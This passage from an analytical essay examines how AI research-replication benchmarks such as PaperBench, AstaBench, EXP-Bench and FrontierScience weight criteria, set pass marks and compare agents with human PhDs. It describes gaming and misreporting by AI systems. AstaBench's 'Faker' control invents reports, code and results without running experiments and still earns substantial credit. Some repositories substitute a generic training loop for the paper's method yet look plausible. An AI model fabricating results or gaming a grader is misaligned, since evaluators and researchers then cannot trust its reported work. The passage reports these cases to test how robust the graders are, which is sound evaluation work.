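The division of weight also matters outside the research literature. OpenAI lists PaperBench in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 among the tests of whether a model could improve AI systems by itself. The company's threshold for "High" capability is the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer. An engineer who writes code that never runs would not meet that description, so a single PaperBench percentage is weak evidence on the question without the scores by type. (The scores in the system card come from a 10-paper subset without web browsing, so they are not comparable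 with those above.)

### Two agents under different weights

In the 2025 comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in BasicAgent, Sonnet was better at writing code and o1 was better at getting code to run. The table recalculates the comparison by applying several sets of weights to their average type scores. The last column gives Sonnet's lead with its standard error, which is how much the lead would typically vary if the whole experiment were repeated.

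| Weights for code / execution / results | Sonnet | o1 | Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench's own (published scores) | 21.0% | 13.2% | +7.8 ± 0.9 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 35.4% | 19.5% | +15.9 ± 1.4 |
| 53 / 33 / 14 (average leaf counts) | 19.5% | 12.2% | +7.3 ± 0.9 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 12.6% | 8.4% | +4.2 ± 0.6 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 9.7% | 6.3% | +3.4 ± 0.5 |
| 17 / 33 / 50 | 6.9% | 5.2% | +1.7 ± 0.5 |
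| 10 / 70 / 20 | 4.9% | 5.9% | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 1.8% | 5.7% | −3.9 ± 1.1 |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | 1.3% | 2.9% | −1.6 ± 0.6 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.7% | 0.0% | +0.7 ± 0.3 |

Sonnet's lead under any weights is

$$L = 15.9\,w_C - 3.9\,w_E + 0.7\,w_R$$

where $w_C$, $w_E$ and $w_R$ are the weights for code, execution and results and add up to 1. If code has at least a fifth of the weight, Sonnet leads however the rest is divided. Below a fifth, the order depends on where the weight goes. If it all goes to execution, o1 takes the lead as soon as code falls below 20%. If execution and results share it equally, code has to fall below 9%. And if it all goes to results, o1 never leads, because it matched none.

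Sonnet's lead under code-heavy weights is many times its standard error, so that side of the reversal is firm. o1's advantage in execution is less certain, at 3.9 points with a standard error of 1.1 from three runs of each agent. If the two agents were equally good at running code, a gap that large would appear about 3% of the time, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that o1 was better. The evidence for Sonnet's advantage on results is weaker still, because with so few runs a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in seven. Near the crossover, the lead is too small to tell which agent is ahead.

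The standard errors also treat the three type scores as independent, although one good run can raise all of them, and they don't account for the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of unmet execution criteria, that alone could produce Sonnet's execution score of 1.8%.

Changing the agent's instructions reversed the order of o1 and Sonnet under PaperBench's own weights, whereas reweighting the BasicAgent scores reverses it only under weights that few evaluators would choose. With IterativeAgent, o1 beat Sonnet by 24.4% to 16.1% and scored higher on both code and execution. Sonnet could lead there only if results held at least 79% of the weight. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

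Changing the weights affects the scores much more than the ranking. Sonnet leads in all three cases, but its score falls from 21.0% to 12.6% with equal weights and to 6.9% with weights of 17/33/50. Anyone who reads the headline score as the share of a paper that an agent can replicate is therefore relying heavily on the choice of weights.

### Weighting by importance

PaperBench weights each part of a rubric by how important it is to the paper being replicated. Two research engineers draft each rubric, their colleagues review it, and one of the paper's authors then checks it, often over several rounds. The author is well placed to judge which experiments support the main claim and which are side issues. Weighting by importance also gives an agent with limited time a reason to attempt the main experiment first.

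This is a good argument for the weights within each part of a paper, but a less convincing one for code's 50–60% share. The procedure that Starace and colleagues describe includes no step for deciding how much unexecuted code is worth compared with a reproduced finding. Someone who wrote a paper on image generators knows which of its experiments matter most, but has no special knowledge of how to divide credit between writing an experiment and completing it. That division depends on what the evaluators want to measure.

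Other benchmarks set these shares directly. *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, gives 60% of the score to the accuracy of the reproduced data, 30% to the correctness of the code, and 5% each to the agent's grasp of the method and the completeness of its work. An agent that produced no accurate data could therefore score at most 40%.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) grades agents on whole research projects and gives half of its overview score to the experimental stage, because that is where the agent tests the claims it has to establish. That stage has four equally weighted parts: building the method, running the code, the quality of the evidence for each claim, and how far the agent got towards completing each claim. Building the method is therefore worth an eighth of the overview score. The 25/25/50 row above roughly follows this division.

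Neither set of shares is objectively correct, but readers can see and dispute both, whereas PaperBench's readers have to work the shares out themselves.

### Equal weights

If nobody can justify a particular set of weights, equal weights are an obvious alternative, and they have some empirical support. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews attempts to predict outcomes by adding up several measures. One study predicted how professors would later rate psychology graduate students from a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, although only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison. Weights fitted statistically to part of the data reached a correlation of 0.38 when tested on the rest, while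 equal weights reached 0.48.

Dawes explains that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. Once they have chosen sensible measures, many different weights give similar results. For instance, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. Applied to rubrics, this suggests that rubric writers should spend more effort on writing good criteria and less on deciding whether a node deserves a weight of 2 or 3.

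PaperBench's 2025 results fit this pattern. With equal weights for the three types, the six BasicAgent models keep their published order, except that Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini swap the last two places. Only Sonnet and o1 can finish first under any weights, because for each of the other four models, one of those two scores at least as high on every type. Dawes makes a similar observation about a dispute over police ammunition in Denver. All but eight of the candidate bullets were inferior to some other candidate, so any weighting would have selected one of the eight. The policymakers could not agree on weights, and the researchers advising them suggested equal ones. The city accepted the bullet that came out best.

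But Dawes writes that equal weighting of unlike measures would be "nonsensical" unless they are first put on a common scale, with similar amounts of variation. PaperBench's type scores do not meet this condition. Among the six BasicAgent models, code scores span 30 points, execution scores span 6 and result scores span less than 1. Result scores vary so little that they can do little to separate the agents, whatever their weight.

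Measurement specialists therefore distinguish a nominal weight, which the evaluator assigns, from an effective weight, which describes how much a component contributes to the differences between final scores. If $S$ is the final score and $x_i$ is a component with nominal weight $w_i$, its effective weight is

$$e_i = \frac{w_i\,\mathrm{cov}(x_i, S)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

For the six models, equal nominal weights of 33% produce effective weights of about 89% for code, 10% for execution and 1% for results, so the ranking still depends almost entirely on code.

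Dividing each type score by its standard deviation across the agents, the usual way to make all three vary by the same amount, would work badly here. The standard deviation of the result scores is 0.3 points, about the same as the standard error of Sonnet's result score, so the differences between agents may be mostly chance. Standardising would give those differences as much influence as the 30-point range in code. Standardised scores also change whenever someone adds an agent to the comparison, so they can't serve as a fixed measure of how much work an agent completed.

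The same problem arises in composite indicators, the single scores that rank countries on subjects such as competitiveness or innovation, for which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives technical guidelines. Kovacic, in *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that people use weights to mean both the importance of each component and the trade-off between components. A weighted average always sets a trade-off, whether or not its designer intended one. If result criteria hold 14% of PaperBench's weight, as the average leaf count suggests, one extra point on code makes up for almost four lost points on results. An author might well agree that the code is important and still reject that trade-off.

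Kovacic says that no weighting scheme suits every case and that the choice can change both scores and ranks. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) examined weights for an index of economic well-being. The index's original weights performed best among the fixed sets it compared, but they had been controversial, and switching to equal weights had reduced the controversy. The paper concluded that equal weights were the least objectionable choice. This argument is about getting people to accept an index, which matters for a benchmark that competing companies use, but it doesn't show that running an experiment and matching its result deserve the same credit.

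### Weighting by difficulty

Liu and colleagues compared how well agents reproduced papers from different source materials, using 150 tasks, ten for each paper. They weighted the tasks by difficulty, with 1 for easy, 2 for medium and 3 for hard. Setting up the software and creating the model are typical easy tasks, while hard tasks include training runs, ablations and comparisons between methods. Within a task, partly meeting a requirement earns half credit.

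Most agents complete the easy tasks whatever material they receive, so those tasks are of little use for comparing materials. If all 150 tasks carried the same number of points before weighting, an agent that completed only the easy ones would score 33% without the difficulty weights and about 17% with them. The 17/33/50 row in the earlier table applies the same 1:2:3 ratio to code, execution and results.

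Difficulty weights make it easier to tell strong agents apart, but they can also change the measured benefit of structured source material. Liu and colleagues expected this material to help most on hard tasks, and their weights give those tasks the most influence. If they were right, the weighting increases the measured benefit. Comparing the weighted and unweighted scores would show by how much.

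Difficulty also changes as agents improve. A training run that most agents fail one year may be routine the next. Evaluators would then have to revise weights based on difficulty and lose the comparison with older scores, or keep outdated weights. The importance of an experiment to its paper is more stable. A step can also be difficult for reasons that have little to do with research, such as an awkward download or an old software library, and PaperBench's approach of giving such a step a small weight seems right.

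### Counting only the results

Counting only results would remove the problem of unexecuted code. PaperBench's lighter variant, Code-Dev, does the opposite and grades only the code. The full PaperBench gives partial credit for writing and running code as well as for matching results. This was hard to avoid in 2025, when four of the six BasicAgent models matched no results. A results-only score would have ranked o1 level with Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though o1 wrote almost four times as much of the required code and ran some of it.

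A results-only score can still give partial credit. *ReproBAIT* (2026) asks agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology, such as models that design proteins. It runs each agent's tool on hidden test data and scores it as a percentage of the published tool's performance on the same measure. An agent can score above 100% by building a better tool. The agent gets no credit for the code itself, but a tool that works fairly well scores higher than one that barely works.

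This approach suits papers whose main product is a tool with one accepted measure of quality. Many PaperBench papers make several claims, including some about why a method works or which component matters, and a single performance figure cannot test those. The percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a trivial program achieves half the published tool's performance, an agent that scores 50% may have reproduced nothing of value, while on another measure 50% could represent most of the work.

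## Scoring the code alone: PaperBench Code-Dev and the comparison with PhDs

In PaperBench Code-Dev, the agent still receives a paper and writes a repository, but the evaluators don't rerun the code, and the judge marks only the code leaves, which are 3,674 of the full benchmark's 8,316 leaves. The score works like the full benchmark's code score, with zero weight on every execution and result leaf.

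Starace and colleagues created the variant mainly to make the benchmark cheaper. Without the experiments, evaluators don't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. Running o1 in IterativeAgent for twelve hours cost about another $400 per paper, and Starace and colleagues expected Code-Dev runs to take half as long. The total for 20 papers would therefore fall from about $9,300 to $4,200. Full evaluations are still expensive. Chen and colleagues say that grading one set of 20 submissions with GPT-5.4 costs about $832, which limits how often they can repeat an evaluation.

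### How well the code score predicts the full score

Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev more accessible but less robust, and recommend it only as a preliminary, noisy indication of performance on the full benchmark. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, and the best-fitting line was

$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{Code-Dev score} + 0.05$$

with both scores written as fractions. On this line, perfect code corresponds to a full score of 50%, which fits the earlier estimate that code holds about half the weight. But a correlation of 0.48 means that the code score accounts for only 23% of the variation in the full score. Someone who used the line to predict o1's full scores would make errors only about 12% smaller than someone who guessed the average every time.

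One likely reason is that code's share of the rubric differs from paper to paper, so the same code score can contribute very different amounts to the full score. Averaging over all 20 papers smooths out these differences. Across the ten combinations of model and set-up that Starace and colleagues tested, the correlation between the average code score and the average full score is above 0.99. However, those agents earned almost all their credit from code, so a high correlation was almost inevitable. It should weaken as agents get better at running experiments.

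*HiRAS* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer systems. It compares the HiRAS system, in which "manager" agents supervise others that plan, write and run the code, with two earlier systems, PaperCoder and AutoReproduce. All three were tested on both versions of the benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout.

| System and model | Code-Dev | Full PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
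| AutoReproduce, Qwen3-Coder | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| PaperCoder, Qwen3-Coder | 26.2% | 11.5% |
| HiRAS, Qwen3-Coder | 34.3% | 19.1% |
| PaperCoder, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| AutoReproduce, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.8% | 17.1% |
| HiRAS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.1% | 21.5% |

The full scores are 43–56% of the code scores, roughly what the code alone would earn, so these systems probably got little credit for running experiments. The ranking still changes in places. With Qwen3-Coder, HiRAS has a lower code score than either older system with DeepSeek-V3.1, but a higher full score. HiRAS has an agent that runs the program and reports errors, which could explain why it does better when execution is also scored.

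Hong and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the code ran. In one case, the score fell from 69.7% to 11.3% once execution counted, largely because files failed to import one another. Credit for the code counts in both scores, so import failures can explain the whole drop only if code held 16% or less of that paper's weight. Otherwise, the judge must also have marked the code more harshly the second time.

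### DeepCode and the PhDs

In December 2025, Li, Li and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong reported in *DeepCode* that their system of the same name had surpassed human experts. The system condenses a paper into a plan, then writes the files one at a time, keeping short summaries of those it has finished. It can also look up code from related projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode averaged 73.5% over the 20 papers. On the three papers with a complete human baseline, it scored 75.9%, against 72.4% for the PhDs.

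All of these scores are for code alone. Li and colleagues report that the judge read the repository, marked only the rubric's code leaves and did not rerun anything. Before submitting its code, DeepCode ran it on test data that it had generated itself. This helped it correct misspelt variable names, missing software packages and wrong command-line arguments, and raised its scores on three papers by 3.7–6.5%. But a program can run on test data and still fail to complete the paper's experiments or match their results.

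The PhDs' 72.4% is also a code score. Their Replication Score, which includes execution and results, was 41.4%. The table compares scores on the same three papers. The results for AiScientist and Codex are averages of the scores Chen and colleagues published for each paper.

| | Code only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs, best of three attempts | 72.4% | 41.4% |
| DeepCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | Not tested |
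| AiScientist, Gemini 3 Flash | Not reported | 33.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 33.1% |
| AiScientist, GLM-5 | Not reported | 31.1% |
| o1 | Not reported | 26.6% |

The full-rubric scores for AiScientist and Codex date from April 2026 and come from a different judge, so the comparison with the PhDs is rough. Still, none of these agents reached the human score when scores included execution and results.

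DeepCode might have passed 41.4% on the full rubric. Code seems to account for 40–51% of the weight on these three papers, so DeepCode's code alone would have earned about 30–39%. It would also have needed between 5% and 18% of the credit for execution and results. That is modest, but the 2025 agents in PaperBench mostly earned less, and nobody has published a full PaperBench score for DeepCode.

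DeepCode's introduction says that o1 achieves a "replication score" of 42.4%, far below 72.4% for human experts. PaperBench lists both numbers as code scores, and the corresponding Replication Scores are 26.0% and 41.4%. In addition, o1's score covers all 20 papers, while the human score covers three. DeepCode defines "replication score" for its own experiments only later in the paper, so readers of the introduction could easily miss the distinction. The paper also mentions the rubrics' 8,316 components without adding that fewer than half count towards a code score.

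### How strong the code comparison is

Li and colleagues have a good defence of the comparison itself, because they set DeepCode's code score against the humans' code score, not against the humans' lower full-benchmark score of 41.4%. The two code scores are comparable even though the humans attempted the full task, since o1 scored almost the same on Code-Dev alone (43.4%) as on the code leaves of the full benchmark (43.3%). In the abstract, Li and colleagues claim only that DeepCode surpasses experts "on key reproduction metrics", which is accurate if code quality is the metric. They are less careful in the conclusion, where they claim higher "reproduction accuracy".

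Code-Dev also gave Li and colleagues a cheap measure that other groups had already used. DeepCode cost about $9 per paper to run, roughly the same as grading each submission. Code scores also have some value of their own, because reading the code can reveal that a program uses the wrong method even though it runs without errors. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes repositories that replace a paper's algorithm with a generic training loop and still produce plausible results.

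DeepCode's published three-paper score is slightly too low. Li and colleagues report 75.9% in the text, based on per-paper means that don't match the individual runs. The nine runs average 76.7%, the figure given in an appendix. DeepCode's score is also an average of three attempts, whereas the human score uses the best of three. Taking DeepCode's best run on each paper gives 80.4%, which would extend its lead from about 4 points to 8.

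But three papers are a very small sample, and the human score uses only one selected attempt at each. The humans were also trying to complete the whole replication, so they had to split at most 48 hours between writing code and running experiments. They might have written better code if only the code had been scored. But they were also allowed to use AI assistants.

The judge also adds doubt because it is least accurate on code. Using the same judge for everyone makes the comparison fair only if its errors affect human and AI-written code equally, and nobody has tested this. Hong and colleagues show how badly a judge can misread a repository. On Paper2Code, another benchmark, they had o3-mini, the model behind PaperBench's judge, rate repositories from 1 to 5 against the paper. Empty repositories received 3.89, and repositories with only configuration and documentation files received 4.67,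 more than any system's actual code. Adding the number of files, the folder structure and clearer instructions to the prompt lowered these ratings to 1.0 and 2.68. PaperBench's judge answers narrower questions and sees a list of the files, so it is probably less prone to such mistakes.

The comparison therefore shows only that, on three papers, an automated judge that read the code rated DeepCode's work as equal to or better than the PhDs'. It does not show whether DeepCode's code would complete the experiments and reproduce the findings.

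Li and colleagues also compared DeepCode with commercial coding tools on five papers. They give DeepCode's score as 84.8% in the text and 85.4% in the table, against 58.7% for Claude Code and 58.4% for Cursor. The table uses only DeepCode's first run on each paper. Its average over all three runs was 82.2%, more than 23 points ahead of both tools. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap is good evidence that DeepCode's design helps it write code that satisfies the rubric. But only one of the five papers is in the human subset, so the higher score does not show a larger lead over the PhDs. Another of the five is the physics paper, where DeepCode's 91% covers just 6% of the leaves.

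### Later scores and their labels

Hu and colleagues published the highest of these Code-Dev scores in August 2026. Their system, ReproAgent, turns the paper into a list of requirements and checks each file against them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7%, 0.2 points above DeepCode. Hu and colleagues ran it only once per paper, and each system leads on 10 of the 20 papers, so there is no real difference between them. On the three papers with a human baseline, however, ReproAgent averages 70.7%, below the PhDs' 72.4%, while DeepCode scores above the PhDs.

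| System and model | Code score | Label for the score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% | Replication Score |
| HiRAS, Claude Sonnet | 64.1% | PaperBench-CodeDev |
| HiRAS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.4% | PaperBench-CodeDev |
| ReproAgent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% | PaperBench Code-Dev |
| ReproAgent, Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | PaperBench Code-Dev |

Hong and colleagues label their tables clearly and report both versions of the benchmark, although in their introduction they describe the Code-Dev result as simply "on PaperBench". The HiRAS scores in this table were judged by o3-mini. When GPT-4o-mini judged HiRAS with DeepSeek-V3.1, the code score was 43.1% instead of 57.4%, a 14-point difference that readers can't account for unless the score is labelled with the judge as well as the benchmark.

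Hu and colleagues label ReproAgent's own score correctly but compare it with scores from the full benchmark. Their main table, headed Code-Dev, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BasicAgent at 19.8%. That figure is the average of the per-paper scores for the full rubric published by Starace and colleagues, whose headline figure is slightly higher, at 21.0%. The matching code score is 35.4%, which Hu and colleagues list in an appendix. Against that baseline, ReproAgent's advantage shrinks from 53.9 points to 38.3, and part of the remaining gap comes from its newer model.

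The same mistake has a larger effect on their comparison of systems that use Gemini 3 Flash. Hu and colleagues report 39.7% for ReproAgent and 30.5% for AiScientist, and conclude that ReproAgent is the strongest. But AiScientist's score comes from Chen and colleagues' full evaluation, which also grades execution and results. If code accounts for 50–60% of the weight, AiScientist's code score must be higher than ReproAgent's unless AiScientist earned more than about 17–21% of the credit for execution and results. AiScientist could easily be the better system on either measure. Hu and colleagues' tests of ReproAgent's components don't have this problem, because they use code scores throughout. Removing the list of requirements lowered ReproAgent's score by 14.1 points, and removing the code it draws from related projects lowered it by 18.1.

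*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) labels its benchmark more precisely, as the "lite subset" of Code-Dev, and explains that the test does not require the code to run or the results to match. This makes clear that the scores cover only some of the papers and only the code.

Another way to test systems such as DeepCode is to run the code they write. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) compares DeepCode with other systems on 40 papers released after 2025. It uses two datasets per paper to measure the gap in performance between each system's code and the original researchers' code. Code that does not run counts as zero performance.

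## Combining criteria into a task score: average, threshold or all-or-nothing

If an evaluator gives a zero to code that does not run, that one failure cancels everything else the agent did well. PaperBench instead uses a weighted average, so an agent can make up for a missed criterion by meeting another one. An evaluator can also count a task as a success once its score reaches a pass mark, such as 80%. For one research agent's work on 40 tasks, averaging gives a headline score of 82%, an 80% pass mark gives 60%, and requiring every criterion gives 10%.

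### From an average to a pass rate

Suppose a task has $n$ equally weighted criteria, and an agent meets each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. It meets $np$ criteria on average, so its expected partial-credit score is $np/n = p$, however long the rubric is. To pass an all-criteria test, it must meet the first criterion, the second and so on up to the last, so the probabilities multiply:

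$$\text{average score} = p, \qquad \text{all-criteria pass rate} = p^n$$

| Average score | Pass rate, 5 criteria | Pass rate, 10 criteria | Pass rate, 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If an agent must meet all ten of a task's criteria to pass, and its chance of meeting each is independent of the others, raising that chance from 70% to 80% adds only 8 percentage points to the pass rate, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55. Longer rubrics make an all-criteria test much harder to pass. An agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each leaf criterion in PaperBench would pass the smallest rubric tree (69 leaves) about half the time and one of median size (192 leaves) about 15% of the time.

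A longer rubric isn't always a harder test, though. If a writer splits "rerun trains both methods" into one criterion per method, the agent must do the same work to pass. The pass rate falls only when the writer adds a new requirement or the judge makes mistakes. Those mistakes compound here as they do in a chain of dependent criteria. With 13 criteria and a judge that recognises a met criterion 95% of the time, a flawless submission would pass only 51% of the time.

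In practice, criteria are rarely independent. Suppose that in a fraction $\rho$ of tasks a single event, such as whether the software installs, decides all the criteria together, and that in the remaining tasks they are independent. The correlation between any two criteria is then $\rho$, and

$$\text{all-criteria pass rate} = \rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,p^n$$

For an agent that meets 70% of ten criteria, a correlation of 0.1 between criteria raises the pass rate from 3% to 9.5%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 23%. The average stays at 70%. Correlation concentrates the failures in fewer tasks, so more tasks have none. If every criterion in a task passed or failed together, the pass rate would equal the average.

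Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect and lowers the pass rate. If an agent always meets eight of ten criteria and meets each of the other two only 10% of the time, its average is 82%. If the criteria are independent, its pass rate is 1%, compared with 14% if all ten were equally hard with the same average. An average and a count of criteria are therefore not enough to work out a pass rate reliably.

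### AstaBench's hard research tasks

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from the Allen Institute for AI, reported both kinds of score. One of its benchmarks, E2E-Bench-Hard, has 40 test tasks in AI and language research. The agent receives a hypothesis and the comparisons and measurements needed to test it, and must write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and submit a report. A language model drafted the tasks from trends in highly cited papers, and experts reviewed them. Another version, E2E-Bench, uses simpler tasks.

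The best agent in 2025, Asta Panda running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 68.2% on the hard tasks. Bragg and colleagues noted that an agent with a 70% success rate on each of ten steps would complete only about 3% of experiments. The highest completion rate they mention for the end-to-end tests is 5%. Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University, citing the same results, give a maximum of 3% for the hard version, or about one task in 40.

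In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported much higher scores for their own research agent, Qiushi Engine, using a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro as its language model. It averaged 81.6% and fully completed four of the 40 tasks (10%). Across all tasks, it met 416 of 507 criteria (82.1%). The rubrics have 8 to 17 criteria, with a mean of 12.7, so the formula for independent criteria predicts a pass rate of $0.821^{12.7}$, or about 8%. Using each task's actual number of criteria raises the prediction slightly, to 3.5 completed tasks, close to the observed four.

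This agreement doesn't prove that the criteria were independent. Qiushi Engine usually prepared the data and built the main method, but it lacked repeated runs or other statistical support in 16 tasks. Such differences in difficulty lower the pass rate, and correlated failures raise it, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. Four completions are also too few for a precise test, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

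Assuming that checks are independent can badly underestimate how often an agent passes all of them. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on 70 management consulting tasks, each with about 15 pass/fail checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 58.2% of the checks on average. If the checks were independent, it would have passed all of them on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 14.3%. Its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks, partly because of timeouts and crashes in the code that wrote its files. Asthana and colleagues say that the chance of passing every check falls exponentially with the number of checks, which is true if the checks are independent, but their own results fall far less steeply.

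#### Small gaps and large changes

Qiushi Engine missed exactly one criterion in eight of its 36 incomplete tasks. If it had met those eight criteria, its completion rate would have risen from 10% to 30%, but its average score only from 81.6% to 83.1%. In two of the eight tasks, it lacked only repeated runs of the experiment.

The pass rate's sensitivity also makes comparisons between agents less certain. Li and colleagues describe Qiushi Engine's completion rate as about 3.3 times the best earlier one, but this compares four completed tasks with roughly one. If the two systems were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear about a third of the time. The difference in average scores is at least 13 points, which is more than four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

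The comparison also mixes scores from different judges. On the September 2026 leaderboard, Asta Panda scores 56.5%, nearly 12 points below its score in the 2025 paper, but its cost per task is still $14.487. Asta CodeScientist and a simple agent running GPT-5 also have lower scores and unchanged costs. The most likely explanation is that a newer judge regraded the same work. Li and colleagues state that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every leaderboard entry, but the 3% completion rate comes from the older results and might well be lower under the newer judge.

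Mistakes in the rubric also matter more under an all-criteria rule, because a single impossible or mistaken criterion prevents a pass, whereas it would only lower an average. One task required GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, which Qiushi Engine could not access, so it failed six of the 13 criteria. Another task described FactCC, a tool for checking summaries, as a program that extracts facts, but it actually classifies whether a sentence is consistent with a document. Qiushi Engine noticed the discrepancy and built something like the real tool, but the judge rejected it, probably because it did not match the description.

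Meeting every criterion doesn't mean that the research succeeded, either. In one of the four completed tasks, Qiushi Engine built a model for recognising emotions in dialogue whose F1 score ranged from 0.000 to 0.066, depending on the random starting point. The rubric gave it full marks because it reported the poor result openly and ran all the required comparisons and tests, which can be good research even when the idea is bad.

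### Setting a pass mark

With a pass mark, an agent can miss some criteria and still get full credit for the task. If $\tau$ is the pass mark as a fraction, the agent needs at least $\tau n$ of $n$ equally weighted criteria. With independent criteria, its pass rate is

$$\sum_{k=\lceil \tau n \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $\lceil \tau n \rceil$ is $\tau n$ rounded up to a whole number. The sum adds the probability of meeting exactly $k$ criteria for every $k$ that is high enough. A pass mark of 100% leaves only the last term, $p^n$.

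Li and colleagues list Qiushi Engine's score on each of the 40 tasks, so readers can apply any pass mark. The last two columns show the formula's results for two imaginary agents, one that meets 80% of ten independent criteria and one that meets 70%.

| Pass mark | Qiushi Engine's tasks at or above it | Qiushi Engine's pass rate | Imaginary 80% agent | Imaginary 70% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36 of 40 | 90% | 88% | 65% |
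| 80% | 24 of 40 | 60% | 68% | 38% |
| 90% | 12 of 40 | 30% | 38% | 15% |
| 100% | 4 of 40 | 10% | 11% | 3% |

Qiushi Engine's headline score could be anywhere from 10% to 90% for the same work, depending on the row. The choice of pass mark also changes the gap between agents. The two imaginary agents' average scores are 10 points apart, but a pass mark of 80% puts them 30 points apart and a pass mark of 100% only 8. A pass mark close to the agents' usual scores exaggerates the difference because it passes some tasks and fails others that have similar scores.

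Small details of the pass rule matter when rubrics are short. Qiushi Engine scores exactly 80% on three of the 40 tasks, so requiring more than 80%, instead of at least 80%, would lower its pass rate from 60% to 52.5%. A pass mark of 90% lets an agent miss one criterion in the tasks with 10 to 17 criteria, but none in the two tasks with only eight or nine.

#### FrontierScience-Research

OpenAI researchers use a pass mark to grade FrontierScience-Research, a set of open-ended problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) published 60 of these problems in *FrontierScience*, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. Models answer in writing and do not run experiments or browse the web. Scientists wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem, covering intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. A judge model adds up the points, and an answer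 with at least 7 counts as correct.

At launch, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 shared the highest score, 25%, meaning that about a quarter of their answers earned at least 7 of the 10 points. That pass rate fits a wide range of averages. The average would be 17.5% if a quarter of the answers got exactly 7 points and the rest got none, but over 70% if a quarter got full marks and the rest just missed the pass mark. With ten independent one-point criteria, a 25% pass rate corresponds to an average of about 54%, and the same model would meet all ten criteria only 0.2% of the time.

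The pass mark has a rationale, because Wang and colleagues had the scientists calibrate the problems so that 7 or 8 points represented a successful solution. They also discarded or substantially changed problems on which OpenAI's internal models scored highly. Easier problems or a lower pass mark would have raised the 25% score without any change in the models.

An answer can pass without some of the most important parts, because a pass mark limits only how many points it can lose. In one physics problem on plasma waves, the rubric gives 1.5 points for deriving the condition under which the waves become unstable. An answer that gets this wrong and everything else right earns 8.5 points and passes. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers could use the same rubrics with average points or a different pass mark. An average would show whether the 75% of answers that failed were nearly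 right or almost worthless.

### Conditions that block credit

Evaluators can attach a condition to part of the score instead of making the whole task pass or fail. For each AstaBench criterion, the judge compares the agent's report, its code and the files it produced, and gives no credit for a claim in the report if the code doesn't implement it or the files don't support it. Bragg and colleagues say the final assessment draws on separate scores for the report, code and files. Comparing these with the final marks would show how many criteria had their result changed by the condition. Qiushi Engine's total of 416 criteria met was counted after the condition was applied.

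Bragg and colleagues tested how easily an agent could get credit without doing the research. Their control, Faker, uses GPT-4.1 to make up the report, code and results without running any experiments. It scored 25.4% on the hard tasks and 39.2% on the easier ones, at about 3 cents per task. Asta Panda, using the same model, attempted the experiments and scored 36.6% on the easier tasks, at $7.61 per task. A lot of invented work therefore met the scoring condition.

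Li and colleagues use Faker's 25.4% as a reference point for Qiushi Engine's 81.6%. The comparison is useful, but Faker's score comes from the 2025 paper and probably from a different judge. Regrading Faker's output with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be fairer. Even then, the difference would not isolate the value of running experiments, because the two systems use different models and tools. A rule that requires every criterion to be met is much harder to satisfy with invented results. According to Li and colleagues, Asta Panda and Asta CodeScientist were the only 2025 agents to complete any of the hard tasks.

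#### EXP-Bench

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports partial-credit scores alongside much stricter all-or-nothing ones. Its 461 tasks come from 51 AI papers. For each task, the agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with important parts removed. It must design the experiment, complete the code, run it and draw a conclusion. The scores for design, implementation and conclusion measure agreement with a reference solution, and the execution score is the share of submissions whose code runs. Under the two all-or-nothing scores, a task counts only if every part is correct.

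| Agent and model | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | All except execution | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
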